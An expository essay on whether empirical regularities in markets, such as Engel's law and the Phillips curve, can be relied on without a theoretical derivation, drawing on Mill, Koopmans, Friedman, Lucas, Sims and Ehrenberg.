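# Can an empirical law of markets be accepted without a theoretical derivation?

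## What an empirical law of a market is, and what it means to derive one

An empirical law of a market is a regularity in prices, quantities or spending that people have observed but not yet deduced from a theory of how buyers, sellers or institutions behave. Economists and philosophers of science disagree about whether to accept such a regularity before someone derives it. Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "accept", because a law that is good enough for forecasting next year may be useless for judging a new tax.

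Engel's law is the standard example. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of 199 Belgian working families. Families on poor relief spent 70.89 percent of their budget on food, poor but independent families 67.37 percent, and comfortable families 62.42 percent. Engel concluded that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its spending that goes on food. Though he had only three averages to go on, he took this to hold for any population in any economy (Chai and Moneta 2010) and promptly used the Belgian figures to project demand in Saxony. He also published a finer table covering 29 levels of income, but he extrapolated most of its entries, and four of the income levels did not occur in his data.

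Later researchers supplied the evidence that Engel lacked. Houthakker (1957), in *An International Comparison of Household Expenditure Patterns*, compared about 40 surveys from about 30 countries, and every one confirmed the law. The same pattern appeared in the United States in 2024, when the poorest fifth of households spent 33.0 percent of their before-tax income on food, the middle fifth 12.2 percent and the richest fifth 6.4 percent, according to the US Department of Agriculture's note *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*. But the richest fifth spent about three times as many dollars on food as the poorest.

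Anker (2011), in *Engel's Law Around the World 150 Years Later*, cites a 1932 review by Zimmerman, who found that Engel's law failed for particular families and at particular times, and thought it described no more than half of the world's people. After a century and a half, there is still little theory to explain the law. Standard consumer theory assumes that households choose the best bundle of goods they can afford, but that assumption alone allows the food share to rise or fall with income. Chai and Moneta (2008), in *At the Origins of Engel Curves Estimation*, saw very little progress in explaining why the curves relating spending to income have the shapes they do.

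### Mill's definition

The British philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill gave the term "empirical law" a fairly exact meaning. In *A System of Logic*, he defined it as an observed uniformity that we presume "to be resolvable into simpler laws" but have not yet resolved into them. His example is the return of eclipses. Early astronomers knew the cycle from observation, and it remained an empirical law until their successors explained it by the general laws of celestial motion. The term therefore describes the state of our knowledge about a regularity, which stops being an empirical law once somebody derives it from simpler laws.

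Mill added that simpler laws alone are seldom enough to derive an empirical law. Kepler's laws of planetary orbits follow from the sun's attraction together with each planet's original speed and direction. If the proportion between the attraction and the original motion had been different, the orbits would have had different shapes under the same laws of nature. Mill called such an arrangement of causes a "collocation". Someone who knows only the empirical law cannot tell what collocation it depends on, so Mill would trust the law only within the range of conditions already observed.

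### The Kepler stage and the Newton stage

A century later the econometrician Tjalling Koopmans used the same piece of astronomy to argue about economics. His *Measurement Without Theory* (1947) reviewed a large study of business cycles by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who had measured the ups and downs of many economic series with as little theory as they could. Koopmans placed their study in the "Kepler stage" of inquiry, in which researchers gather facts and find regularities that fit past observations and predict new ones. In the "Newton stage", researchers formulate fundamental laws from which those regularities follow. Koopmans granted that the precedent was encouraging for Burns and Mitchell, since Kepler's regularities did lead to Newton's theory, but he thought economists should pursue both stages at once.

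Koopmans also conceded that the line between the stages is hard to draw. One can regard Newton's law of gravitation as another empirical regularity, in the behaviour of matter. He suggested that it seems more fundamental because it is more elementary, ascribing a simple property to all matter, and therefore more general, covering falling stones as well as planets.

If Koopmans is right, a derivation ties one observed pattern to premises that also rest on observation, though usually on much more of it and of more varied kinds. A demand for a derivation is then a demand for wider observational support, and it is fair to ask in each case how much wider the support becomes.

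### What an empirical law is not

Of the other things that look like empirical laws on a chart, accidental runs are the most troublesome. If 640 people guess each year whether the stock market will rise or fall, and each guess is no better than a coin toss, about ten of them will be right six years in a row. Their record is real, but it gives no reason to expect them to be right a seventh time. Mill warned that a coincidence may occur repeatedly and still be due to chance. The test is whether it occurs more often than chance would produce.

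An accounting identity has the opposite fault, since it cannot fail. The shares in a household budget add up to 100 percent, so when the share of nourishment in Engel's table falls from 70.89 to 62.42 percent, the share of everything else has to rise from 29.11 to 37.58 percent. The fall in food's share as income rises is an empirical discovery, but the equal rise in the combined share of everything else follows by arithmetic, and reporting it as a second law would count one finding twice.

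An empirical law need not claim that one thing causes another. Summer always follows spring, but spring does not cause summer, because both result from the heat of the sun. Engel's figures compare different families at one time, so they do not show what happens when one family's income rises. Richer and poorer families may also differ in other ways that affect what they eat, such as the number of children, and Houthakker took family size into account for this sort of reason. Mill mostly used the term "empirical law" for regularities not yet known to be causal, though he also allowed it to cover those known to be causal but expected to be traced to deeper causes. Most of the contested claims about markets are of the first kind.

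Some laws hold "other things equal". Under the law of demand, for example, people buy less of a good if its price rises and nothing else changes. Other things do change, so price and quantity may rise together in the raw data, for instance when incomes are growing, without refuting the law. An empirical law in Mill's sense, by contrast, describes what observers have found with all the causes at work. In a 1967 address, which Chai and Moneta quote, Houthakker counted this as an advantage because it lets economists avoid the "other things equal" assumption, which he called the bane of economic theory. He also conceded that an observed regularity has only limited credibility until it fits into a theory.

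### Three ways to derive a regularity

To derive a regularity is to deduce it from assumptions that do not already contain it. In economics the assumptions most often concern individual behaviour. Suppose that a household must first buy a minimum of food costing *c*, and then spends a fixed fraction *b* of whatever remains on further food. If its total budget is *y*, the share that goes on food is

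*b* + (1 − *b*) × *c* / *y*

and this falls as *y* rises, which is Engel's law. The formula can even come close to Engel's numbers. His three groups spent on average 649, 845 and 1,214 francs a year. With a minimum of 250 francs and a fraction of 53 percent, the formula gives food shares of 71.1, 66.9 and 62.7 percent, all within half a point of the real ones.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the two numbers in the formula could be adjusted to suit three observations. Taking the 250 francs from the budgets only restates Engel's table in algebra. The derivation is stronger if the minimum comes from a separate source, such as the cost of a diet that keeps a working family alive, and if the same assumption explains other household behaviour. Koopmans wanted premises of this sort, which he called structural equations. Each describes one behaviour, rule or technology, such as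 how much buyers demand at each price, and the observed figures result from all of them together.

Other derivations start from the rules of an institution. If an exchange forbids any share to trade more than 10 percent above or below the previous day's close, no daily change on that exchange can exceed 10 percent. This holds whatever traders want or know, as long as the exchange enforces the rule.

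One can also derive a pattern from statistics alone. The top ten investment funds by last year's return will, on average, do less well this year. This follows whatever the managers do, as long as returns depend partly on luck and the luck does not carry over. Such a derivation gives good reason to expect the pattern to recur, but it gives very little information about the market, because the same pattern appears in school examinations and golf.

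### What the law is for

The least demanding use of an empirical law is forecasting under unchanged conditions. A grocery chain can use this year's survey to forecast what share of income its poorer customers will spend on food next year, without knowing why the share is high. Koopmans, raising an objection to his own view, reasoned that a regularity produced by several patterns of behaviour will persist as long as each of them does, even if nobody knows what they are.

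In practice, people soon extend such forecasts beyond the data behind them. Houthakker advised planners who had no data for a country to assume that food spending rises by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in total spending. Anker quotes this advice and also reports later estimates by Seale and Regmi, which range from about 0.7 percent in poor countries to between 0.1 and 0.3 percent in rich ones. The direction of Engel's law, that food spending rises more slowly than total spending, held across countries far better than the number did.

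Predicting the effect of a policy is harder. Suppose a government gives each family on relief an extra 100 francs a year. From Engel's figures, one would expect the share of food in their budgets to drop by about two points. That prediction assumes that families spend a grant as they would spend wages, and that food prices do not change when thousands of families receive it together. Engel's table contains no evidence on either point. Reiss (2019) gives the general reason in *Theory and Evidence in Economics*, which is that policies seldom apply to situations just like those the evidence came from, and often create new ones. Koopmans considered this kind of prediction the most important purpose of studying economic fluctuations, which largely explains why he was so impatient with measurement that lacked a theory.

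Explaining a law is a different aim. Koopmans considered an explanation genuine only if it traced economic facts to how people behave within given institutions and technology, and took nothing economic for granted. Engel offered the beginnings of such an explanation. He thought human wants form a hierarchy with nourishment at the bottom, so a family whose income falls gives up other things first. This is plausible and goes beyond the budget figures, but a forecaster can do without it, and an official setting the size of a grant would need something much more exact.

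### Some statistical terms

Each of these uses first requires showing that the regularity exists. An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. An analyst claims that a share index earns more in January than in other months. Over 100 years, the January return has been 1 percentage point higher on average, with a lot of variation from year to year.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the analyst tries to reject, here that January is no different from the other months. To test it, the analyst estimates how far the 100-year average would typically be from zero by chance alone. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by that distance. If that distance is half a point, the t-statistic is 2. If the null hypothesis were true, a t-statistic at least that far from zero would occur about 5 percent of the time, and many researchers treat 2 as the threshold for taking a result seriously.

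Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If January really is better by 1 point, a test on 100 years of data has a power of about 52 percent. With 25 years of data, the typical error doubles to 1 point and the power drops to about 17 percent, so failing to find the effect would be weak evidence against it.

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the result if one is true by its probability if a stated rival is true. On the usual bell-curve assumption, the observed difference of 1 point is about 7.4 times as probable if the true difference is 1 point as it is if there is none. But the observed difference is equally probable if there is no true difference or if the true difference is 2 points, because it lies halfway between 0 and 2. The ratio for those two hypotheses is therefore 1, and a century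 of data does not help decide between them. A result that is improbable under the null hypothesis does not automatically support the rival an analyst prefers.

Out-of-sample data are data not used to find or fit the regularity. For the January claim, these could be data from the years after the analyst published it, or the records of an exchange in another country that the analyst had never examined.

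Two more terms describe how share prices would behave without such a pattern. In a random walk, each step is independent of the steps before it. If a coin toss decides whether a price rises or falls by one dollar, the chance of another rise after three in a row is still one half. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that asset prices already reflect available information. If everybody knew that shares rise in January, investors would buy in December and push prices up until no January gain remained. This argument is a small derivation because it deduces the behaviour of prices from an assumption about how informed traders compete.

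## Why a regularity without a derivation may fail when conditions change

The main argument for demanding a derivation starts from what the observer of a regularity does not know. Mill set it out in the same chapter that defines empirical laws, and it has four steps:

1. A regularity that results from several causes depends on how those causes combine, as well as on the law that each of them follows.
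2. No law fixes how causes combine, so a collocation that exists in one place or period may be absent from another.
3. Someone who has not derived the regularity does not know whether it depends on a collocation, or on which one.
4. Nobody can therefore rely on it beyond the time, place and circumstances in which people have observed it.

Mill gave the example of coal beds on earth, which, as far as anyone had seen, rested only on certain kinds of rock. He would not extend this to the moon, even if the moon has coal, because the moon may have started with different materials that settled in a different order. He had more confidence in the stages through which an animal grows. People knew these only from observation too, but the stages looked like successive effects of a single cause, and a regularity with a single cause holds wherever nothing counteracts that cause.

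The first step is safe because hardly any market regularity has a single cause. The second is more doubtful. Mill was thinking of how matter is distributed in the universe, which follows no rule, whereas rules or competition keep some economic arrangements in place. A limit on daily price changes lasts because the exchange enforces it, and a shop that charges double for milk will soon lose its customers. But anyone who uses this objection against Mill has to know which arrangement the regularity depends on, and that knowledge already provides much of a derivation.

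Mill also allowed an empirical law to be extended to cases close to those observed. People who knew only that day had followed night for five thousand years could safely expect the sun to rise tomorrow, since causes that have lasted so long are unlikely to end within a day, but they could not safely expect it to rise twenty thousand years from now. Mill imagined a bedridden man who could hear Niagara but had never seen it. The man might expect the sound to last forever, but anyone who knew that it came from water wearing away a barrier of rock could estimate when it would stop.

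Mill held that if a cause has lasted a long time, that is some evidence that it will continue, but its presence in one country is no evidence that it is present in another. By this rule, Engel was not justified in using Belgian budgets to project demand in Saxony.

### Controlled comparison as the other way out

Mill allowed another remedy besides derivation. Under the Method of Difference, an investigator compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in outcome to it. Mill thought the method could not be used in social science, where he considered experiments impossible.

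Economists have since found ways to run experiments. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned several thousand Americans to insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. People with free care used considerably more of it. The researchers could conclude that the charges caused the difference without a theory of household behaviour, because random assignment had made the groups alike in other ways.

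Even a controlled experiment takes place under particular background conditions. Amy Finkelstein (2007) studied how American hospitals changed after the federal government introduced Medicare, its insurance for the elderly, in 1965. The rise in hospital spending was more than six times what evidence from individual changes in insurance, such as the RAND health insurance experiment, would have predicted. One likely reason is that millions of newly insured patients give hospitals reason to build new wings, while a few thousand insured people scattered over several cities do not. The RAND experiment had established that insurance affects spending, but only under conditions in which hospitals stayed much the same.

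The philosopher Nancy Cartwright goes further than Mill. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that regularities in general, including those of physics, come from what she calls nomological machines. These are arrangements of parts with stable capacities, sufficiently shielded from interference, that produce regular behaviour when they run repeatedly. Mill thought that a law with one cause needed no special arrangement, only the absence of counteracting causes, but Cartwright thinks an arrangement is always necessary. On her view, a regularity still depends on its conditions after it has been derived. People can learn from the derivation what those conditions are, but they still have to check whether they hold in the new case.

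### Koopmans's three arguments

Koopmans made a similar complaint about the book by Burns and Mitchell. To look for changes in the business cycle over time, Burns and Mitchell had concentrated on seven American series: pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars, railway bond yields, the interest rate on call money, railway share prices, the number of shares traded, and bank clearings adjusted for prices. They justified the choice in a few lines. Koopmans objected that nobody can say which series matter without some idea of how fluctuations arise and whom they hurt. Wide swings in the call money rate, for example, may be unimportant if employment is steady.

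This is a fair criticism of a research plan, but a weak objection to a regularity found by following the plan. A pattern in pig iron production is no less real if the researcher had a poor reason for studying pig iron. Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*, consider the criticism unfair even to the plan, because Mitchell had surveyed nine theories of the business cycle, and he and Burns drew on that literature for their variables.

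Koopmans also argued that measurement without theory wastes data. Burns and Mitchell had summarized each business cycle in a few numbers, such as its length and the size of its rise and fall. They then found only faint signs that cycles had changed over the decades, which surprised them because the economy had changed enormously. Someone who favors empirical laws could find this result encouraging, since the cycle seemed to have continued after the conditions in which people first observed it had changed.

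Koopmans thought the tests had too little power to justify this. A cycle's length is the accumulated effect of many random shocks, so it varies a great deal even when nothing underlying has changed, and a study of a few cycles will miss all but the largest changes. He wanted investigators to go back to the original monthly or quarterly figures and make explicit assumptions about how chance enters each structural equation. He admitted that the conclusions are only as good as those assumptions, which the same data often cannot test.

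In his best-known argument, which concerns policy, Koopmans called a regularity that nobody has traced to behaviour, rules and technology "an instrument of unknown reliability". Such a regularity usually depends on several structural equations at once. One pattern of behaviour may be fairly stable, but assuming that all of them are is much riskier. If five equations each have a 90 percent chance of staying unchanged over the next decade, and they change independently, the chance that all five stay unchanged is only 59 percent. A new policy adds to the risk because it may be designed to change one of the equations.

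An underived regularity may be extremely reliable, and Koopmans gave no reason to doubt that most are. He objected that when its users learn that tastes, technology or the law is changing, they cannot adjust their predictions, because they do not know which of these the regularity depends on.

### A market in which the regularity reverses

Even in a simple market, a regularity can fail while every underlying pattern of behaviour persists. Koopmans therefore conceded too much when he said that a regularity will last as long as those patterns do.

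Take a market for wild berries, with price *p* and quantity *q* measured as differences from their normal levels. Buyers want one crate less for every dollar that the price rises, and pickers supply one crate more. Each side is also subject to shocks, such as a holiday crowd (*u*) or a good week for picking (*v*):

demand: *q* = −*p* + *u*

supply: *q* = *p* + *v*

The price settles where the two are equal, which gives *p* = (*u* − *v*)/2 and *q* = (*u* + *v*)/2. Suppose that the shocks are independent, and that demand shocks have variance *A* and supply shocks variance *B*. An analyst who knows nothing of this collects years of prices and quantities and fits a straight line for quantity against price. The slope of that line is the covariance of price and quantity, (*A* − *B*)/4, divided by the variance of price, (*A* + *B*)/4:

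slope = (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*)

If demand shocks have three times the variance of supply shocks, the slope is +0.5, and the analyst may conclude that, as a law, people buy more berries when the price is higher. If the ratio becomes 1 to 3, perhaps because holiday crowds vary less and the weather varies more, the slope becomes −0.5. The regularity reverses even though buyers and pickers respond to price as before, because it depended on a collocation, namely the relative size of the shocks.

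The consequences for policy are worse. Suppose the government collects a tax of one dollar a crate from the pickers. The price that buyers pay goes up by 50 cents and the quantity falls by half a crate, whatever the sizes of the shocks. Someone who knew that the price would rise by 50 cents, and used the fitted line to predict the quantity, would get these answers:

| Demand variance to supply variance | Fitted slope | Predicted change in quantity | Actual change in quantity |
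|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The fitted line gives sound forecasts as long as the variances stay the same. If an analyst learns that berries are a dollar above their normal price this week, and the ratio of the variances is still 3 to 1, the best guess is that half a crate more than usual is being sold. The line fails when the price rises for a new reason.

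Economists met this difficulty as early as 1906, when E. P. Mackeprang of Denmark tried to calculate how strongly demand responds to price. Køhlert (2021), in *Measuring What Exactly*, recounts that he fitted demand against price, then price against demand, and got two different answers. In his book, Mackeprang asked which one to choose and answered "both". In the berry market with a ratio of 3 to 1, the first method implies that when the price is a dollar higher, half a crate more is sold, and the second implies two crates more. In fact, a dollar increase leads buyers to buy one crate less and pickers to supply one crate more, so neither method gives the correct response for either group.

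More data of the same kind would not help. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), Koopmans imagined a prankster who multiplies the true demand equation by 2/3 and the true supply equation by 1/3, adds them together and presents the result as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false one. In the berry example, the prankster's demand curve has a slope of −1/3 instead of the true −1.

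Koopmans noted that an investigator who knew the demand and supply shocks were independent could detect the fraud, because the prankster's made-up shocks are not. But a more careful prankster could choose equations that pass this test. If the true shocks have variances of 3 and 1, a demand slope of −3 and a supply slope of 5/7 also imply independent shocks, and if the shocks are normally distributed, these slopes fit the observations as well as the true ones. This is the identification problem: different structural equations imply the same data, so an investigator has to choose between them on other grounds.

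Koopmans solved this by looking for something that affects only one side of the market, such as rainfall. Suppose rain during the growing season adds one crate to what pickers supply at any given price and does not directly affect buyers. The quantity then rises by half a crate and the price falls by 50 cents. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the true slope of demand, whatever the values of *A* and *B*.

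This requires only a modest theory. We don't have to assume that buyers maximise anything, but we do have to assume that rain affects demand only through the price, and we cannot confirm that from the prices and quantities. If each unit of rain also keeps enough shoppers at home to reduce demand by a third of a crate, the same calculation gives a slope of −0.5, and we could not detect the error from the figures.

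### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the most famous case of an economic regularity that broke down after people tried to use it. In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips compared British unemployment with the growth of money wages, meaning wages in pounds with no correction for prices. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, began with the years from 1861 to 1913. He sorted them into six groups by their level of unemployment, took the average of each group, and drew a curve through the averages:

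wage growth = 9.638 × (unemployment)^−1.394 − 0.9

with both in percent. The curve gives wage growth of about 2.8 percent a year when unemployment is 2 percent, no growth when it is about 5.5 percent, and a fall of half a percent when it is 10 percent.

The fit depended partly on Phillips's judgement. He fitted an equation with three adjustable constants to six points. The relation hardly appeared in the cycle from 1879 to 1886 until he used a different wage index. He attributed the slow wage growth of the mid-1890s to resistance by employers' federations, and the odd position of 1912 to a coal strike. These explanations are plausible, but he looked for them where the points had strayed from the pattern.

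Humphrey (1986) reports that the observations for 1948 to 1957 lay close to the curve Phillips had fitted to the years before the First World War. This was a hard out-of-sample test, because Britain had since acquired a welfare state and much stronger unions. Hoover points out in *Phillips Curve* that the years between the wars fitted badly, but prices swung violently in those years. Other economists repeated the exercise for other industrial countries and found mostly similar patterns.

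In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a version of the curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth. They guessed that keeping unemployment down to 3 percent would mean inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year, and that stable prices would require 5 to 6 percent unemployment. They warned that policy itself might shift the curve, but according to Humphrey, many readers took it as a lasting menu of choices for governments.

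In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, Friedman (1968) denied that there was a long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He derived this from how wages are set. Workers and employers care about what a wage will buy, so they take expected inflation into account when they bargain. If the central bank raises inflation without warning, prices rise ahead of wages, labour becomes cheaper for employers, and they hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for correspondingly higher wages, and unemployment drifts back to what Friedman called its natural rate. A government that wants to keep unemployment below that rate has to produce more inflation than people expect, year after year.

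A simple model shows how a curve can look stable and then fail. Suppose inflation equals expected inflation plus half the gap between 5 percent and the unemployment rate. As long as people expect no inflation, 3 percent unemployment goes with 1 percent inflation, and a century of data will fall on a straight line. Now suppose the government holds unemployment at 3 percent, and people come to expect whatever inflation they saw the year before. Inflation is 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 10 percent in the tenth.

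Events of the following decade supported Friedman. American unemployment was 5.7 percent in 1963 and 5.9 percent in 1971, but consumer prices rose by 1.3 percent in 1963 and 4.4 percent in 1971. In Britain in 1975, unemployment was between 3 and 5 percent. Phillips's equation gives wage growth of at most 1.2 percent for that range, but wages rose by about a quarter.

The British figure is not a clean test because oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and Phillips had explicitly made an exception for years in or just after a very rapid rise in import prices. The American comparison is better evidence because 1971 came before the oil shock. It also came after Friedman had published his argument and Edmund Phelps had published a similar one in 1967, so neither was explaining a failure that had already happened.

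Friedman's aim is disputed. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address to the American Economic Association?* argues that he wanted to make a case for policy rules over discretion and was not concerned with criticising Phillips-curve policy. Even if this is right, his motives do not affect whether the derivation is valid.

### What the failure does and does not prove

*T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy*, a post by the economist David Glasner on the blog Uneasy Money, reprints the 1947 passage about unknown reliability as a refutation of the Phillips curve, written eleven years before Phillips published it. The criticism largely applies, but not completely, because Phillips did more than fit a curve to data. He began with an account of behaviour in which employers bid wages up quickly when unemployment is low, and workers resist wage cuts when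 it is high.

Phillips even considered whether rising prices push up wages. He imagined an economy in which productivity grows by 2 percent a year, competition among employers raises wages by 3 percent, and import prices also rise by 3 percent. Retail prices then rise by about 1 percent. A cost-of-living clause would not raise wages further, because the adjustment would be part of the 3 percent that employers were already giving. With imports equal to a fifth of national income, Phillips calculated that prices would begin to push wages up only if import prices rose by more than about 13 percent a year.

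The weak point is the 3 percent, because Phillips assumed that employers would bid wages up at the same rate whether they expected prices to be stable or to double. Before 1914 this hardly mattered, because Britain was on the gold standard and prices were no higher in 1913 than in 1861. The curve depended on people having little reason to expect lasting inflation, a condition Phillips left out of his partial derivation.

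In Phillips's own data, unemployment jumped from 2.6 to 17 percent in 1921 and wages fell by 22.2 percent, whereas his fitted equation gives a fall of 0.7 percent. He attributed part of the difference to how fast unemployment rose and part to a 12.8 percent drop in the cost of living, which suggests that money wages followed prices when prices moved a lot. Someone who had only the curve would treat 1921 as an exception, but Friedman's derivation implies that there would be more such exceptions once inflation became normal.

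This strongly supports Mill, though the claim it supports differs slightly from the rule that every law needs a derivation. The curve's long record, out-of-sample success and foreign replications were real, but almost all of them came from periods of low expected inflation, and the policy built on the curve changed those expectations. The curve also had an incomplete derivation, which did not prevent it from failing.

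### Lucas on rules that change with policy

According to Hall and Sargent's *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (2017), the immediate effect of the address was that economists added an adaptive term to the Phillips curve. This let the curve shift with expected inflation, which they estimated from recent inflation. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the revised curve had the same fault as the original.

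The berry market failed because of a change in the shocks. Lucas was concerned with changes in behaviour that a policy itself brings about. Suppose that, under the central bank's existing habits, half of any inflation carries over into the next year. Sensible people will then expect half of last year's inflation, and an economist who studies the data will find

inflation = 0.5 × last year's inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

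According to this equation, holding unemployment at 3 percent would produce inflation of 1 percent, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually 2 percent. If the government finds that acceptable and goes ahead, inflation no longer fades as it used to, and people who notice will stop expecting half of it to disappear. The coefficient on last year's inflation then rises from 0.5 towards 1, and inflation keeps climbing. The equation described the past correctly, but the 0.5 resulted from the old policy.

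Lucas made the same point about consumption and investment. How much of a tax cut households spend depends on whether they think it will last, so a figure estimated from temporary tax cuts poorly predicts how much they would spend from a permanent one. He concluded that economists should derive their predictions from things that policy changes don't affect, mainly people's tastes and the available technology, and work out how people would respond to each new policy.

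This was awkward for Koopmans's side of the earlier debate. The large forecasting models of the 1970s grew out of work by Koopmans and others at the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago. They consisted of structural equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, as he had recommended. Fucidji and Neris call it a historical irony that those models failed in their treatment of policy, the purpose for which Koopmans had said such equations were necessary. A derivation justifies relying on a regularity under new conditions only if its premises still hold, and a behavioural premise such as "households spend 80 percent of extra income" may be no more permanent than the regularity it explains.

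Lucas's argument shows that a regularity can shift when policy changes, but not whether a particular one will, or by how much. People may not notice a new policy, or may not find it worthwhile to change their habits. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice: Theory Without Measurement* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the effect mattered for the equations people were using. Together with the experience of the 1970s, this suggests that the danger is greatest when a policy changes something that people watch closely and have good reason to act on, as they do with rapid inflation.

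### Recent estimates of the curve

Economists still dispute whether the Phillips curve still exists. Fratianni, Gallegati and Giri, writing 61 years after Phillips, described its empirical validity as hotly debated, and the inflation of 2021 and 2022 added new evidence to the dispute.

The most useful recent studies compare places within one country. Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2022) built price indexes for American states going back to 1978. They assume that a change in long-run expected inflation affects all states equally, because the states share a central bank, so it drops out of the comparison. This leaves the effect on inflation of differences in unemployment between states. They found that this effect was small, and that it was already small in the early 1980s, when inflation fell steeply and unemployment was very high. They attribute most of that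 fall to a change in what people expected of the central bank in the long run. An analyst who looked only at national figures would have attributed it to unemployment and found a much steeper Phillips curve.

Terry Fitzgerald, Callum Jones, Mariano Kulish and Juan Pablo Nicolini (2024) came to a related conclusion using city and state data for 1977 to 2017. They found the relation between unemployment and later inflation fairly stable, and argued that it is hard to detect in national data because the central bank reacts to the same conditions. If the bank raises interest rates whenever a booming economy is likely to push up prices, it can remove most of the visible link between unemployment and inflation without changing how firms set prices. As in the berry market, the pattern in the data depends on which shocks get through, which here is determined by the central bank.

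A relation that is stable in ordinary conditions may not be stable in extreme ones. Francesca Cerrato and Giulia Gitti (2022) compared American metropolitan areas and found that from March 2021 the Phillips curve was more than three times as steep as before the pandemic. One explanation is that the curve bends sharply upwards when labour is very scarce, much as Phillips drew it. In that case, the economy moved in 2021 to a steep part of the same curve, where it had seldom been. Another is that supply disruptions changed how firms set prices. The two explanations have different implications for the next boom, and one episode provides little evidence for choosing between them.

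These results are more favorable to Phillips than the usual account of the 1970s. Researchers still seem to find a link between unemployment and inflation when they hold expected inflation constant, which they knew to do because of Friedman's derivation. But they had to estimate the size of the effect from data, because Friedman did not derive it.

### Vining's defence of exploration

Rutledge Vining, a junior researcher at Burns and Mitchell's institute, the National Bureau of Economic Research, replied in 1949 that Koopmans had judged a work of discovery by rules meant for a later stage. *Spatiality and Exploratory Data Analysis in the Theorizing of Routledge Vining* (Khan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Vining pointed out that statistical efficiency is a property of procedures for estimating and testing. It is unclear what efficiency in that sense would mean for a search when the searcher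 does not yet know what there is to find.

Koopmans conceded that there was room for doubt about whether all searching for hypotheses can be described as "a choice from a preassigned range of alternatives". The concession matters because his complaint about wasted data presupposes a list of hypotheses to be tested. It does not affect his complaint about policy. Fucidji and Neris note that Vining more or less declined to argue that point, though he doubted that usefulness to policymakers was the right measure of a study.

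Vining also questioned whether a derivation has to start from individuals. He thought it conceivable that an aggregate such as a national economy or a city has characteristics that nobody could deduce from its members' motives, and said that scientists in other fields would hardly doubt this. Koopmans replied that economists are luckier than physicists, because they are themselves some of the "molecules" of economic life and can question the others. This is a real advantage in explaining why a household buys less meat, but it helps less with the sizes of cities, because no individual intends the overall pattern or could explain it.

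Koopmans preferred structural equations because he expected them to be more stable than surface regularities. Vining's best question was where anyone had shown this, and in 1949 there was little evidence for it. Milton Friedman, who also worked with the National Bureau, had similar doubts. Pinzón Fuchs (2016), in *Macroeconometric modeling as a "photographic description of reality"*, quotes his 1951 hunch that further models along Cowles Commission lines would "in due time, be judged failures". Economists have to find out by observation whether a behavioural equation outlasts the regularity it is supposed to explain, so one who offers a derivation in place of a track record still has to show that the equation is stable.

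### Sims on incredible restrictions

Christopher Sims made the most damaging reply in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). Koopmans's method depends on restrictions like the one about rain, under which a given variable affects one side of a market and not the other. Sims argued that nobody had good reason to believe most of the restrictions in the large models of his day. Modellers left a variable out of an equation because they needed to leave something out, and then described the result as structural. In a passage that Khan quotes, Sims called the identification claimed for these models "incredible", meaning that it could not be believed.

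Frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee, but it can also shift demand, because Americans who read about the frost may rush to buy coffee before the price goes up. This can happen even if the weather in Brazil has no effect on how much Americans like coffee. Once people act on what they expect, almost anything that affects one side of a market can affect the other.

Sims said that the models did useful work in forecasting and policy analysis despite their identification, which is roughly what one would expect if much of their success came from well-fitted empirical regularities. He proposed dropping most of the restrictions. He took a handful of series, such as money, output, prices and unemployment, and predicted each from the past values of all of them. This method, called vector autoregression, is now standard. The French econometrician Edmond Malinvaud, whom Khan also quotes, welcomed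 it as a way to explore data before settling on a model but refused to accept it as a replacement for models.

Sims's objection limits what a derivation can achieve. If the rain assumption is false, the demand slope derived from it is also of unknown reliability, and it is more dangerous than an underived regularity because its users think they know when it applies. But the objection does not make underived regularities sufficient for policy use. A vector autoregression can forecast unemployment without any account of behaviour. To estimate the effect of a central bank raising interest rates on its own initiative, however, analysts have to separate those rises from the ones that merely respond to news about the economy, and the series alone do not determine how to do this. Analysts therefore add assumptions, for instance that output does not react to interest rates within the same month.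 They need fewer assumptions than Koopmans did and can state them in a line or two, which makes the assumptions easier for others to dispute.

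## When repetition under varied conditions is enough

Koopmans and Sims had to work with the histories of a few national economies, which nobody can rerun. The British statistician Andrew Ehrenberg studied how households buy ordinary goods such as coffee, soap and petrol, where studies are easier to repeat. From the late 1950s he worked with consumer panels, in which several thousand households record their purchases each week. A researcher who finds a pattern among British buyers of detergent can look for it again among American buyers, or among buyers of dog food ten years later.

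Ehrenberg thought that theory should come after well-established results. In *Repeat-Buying*, Ehrenberg (1988) argued that nobody can explain how consumers decide without first knowing what they do, including which factors make no difference. The book describes how people buy and leaves open why they prefer one brand to another. Ehrenberg's earlier article, *Models of Fact*, proposed noting some simple patterns, finding out how widely they hold, and only then combining them into a mathematical model. Ehrenberg mockingly called building the model without the facts "sonking".

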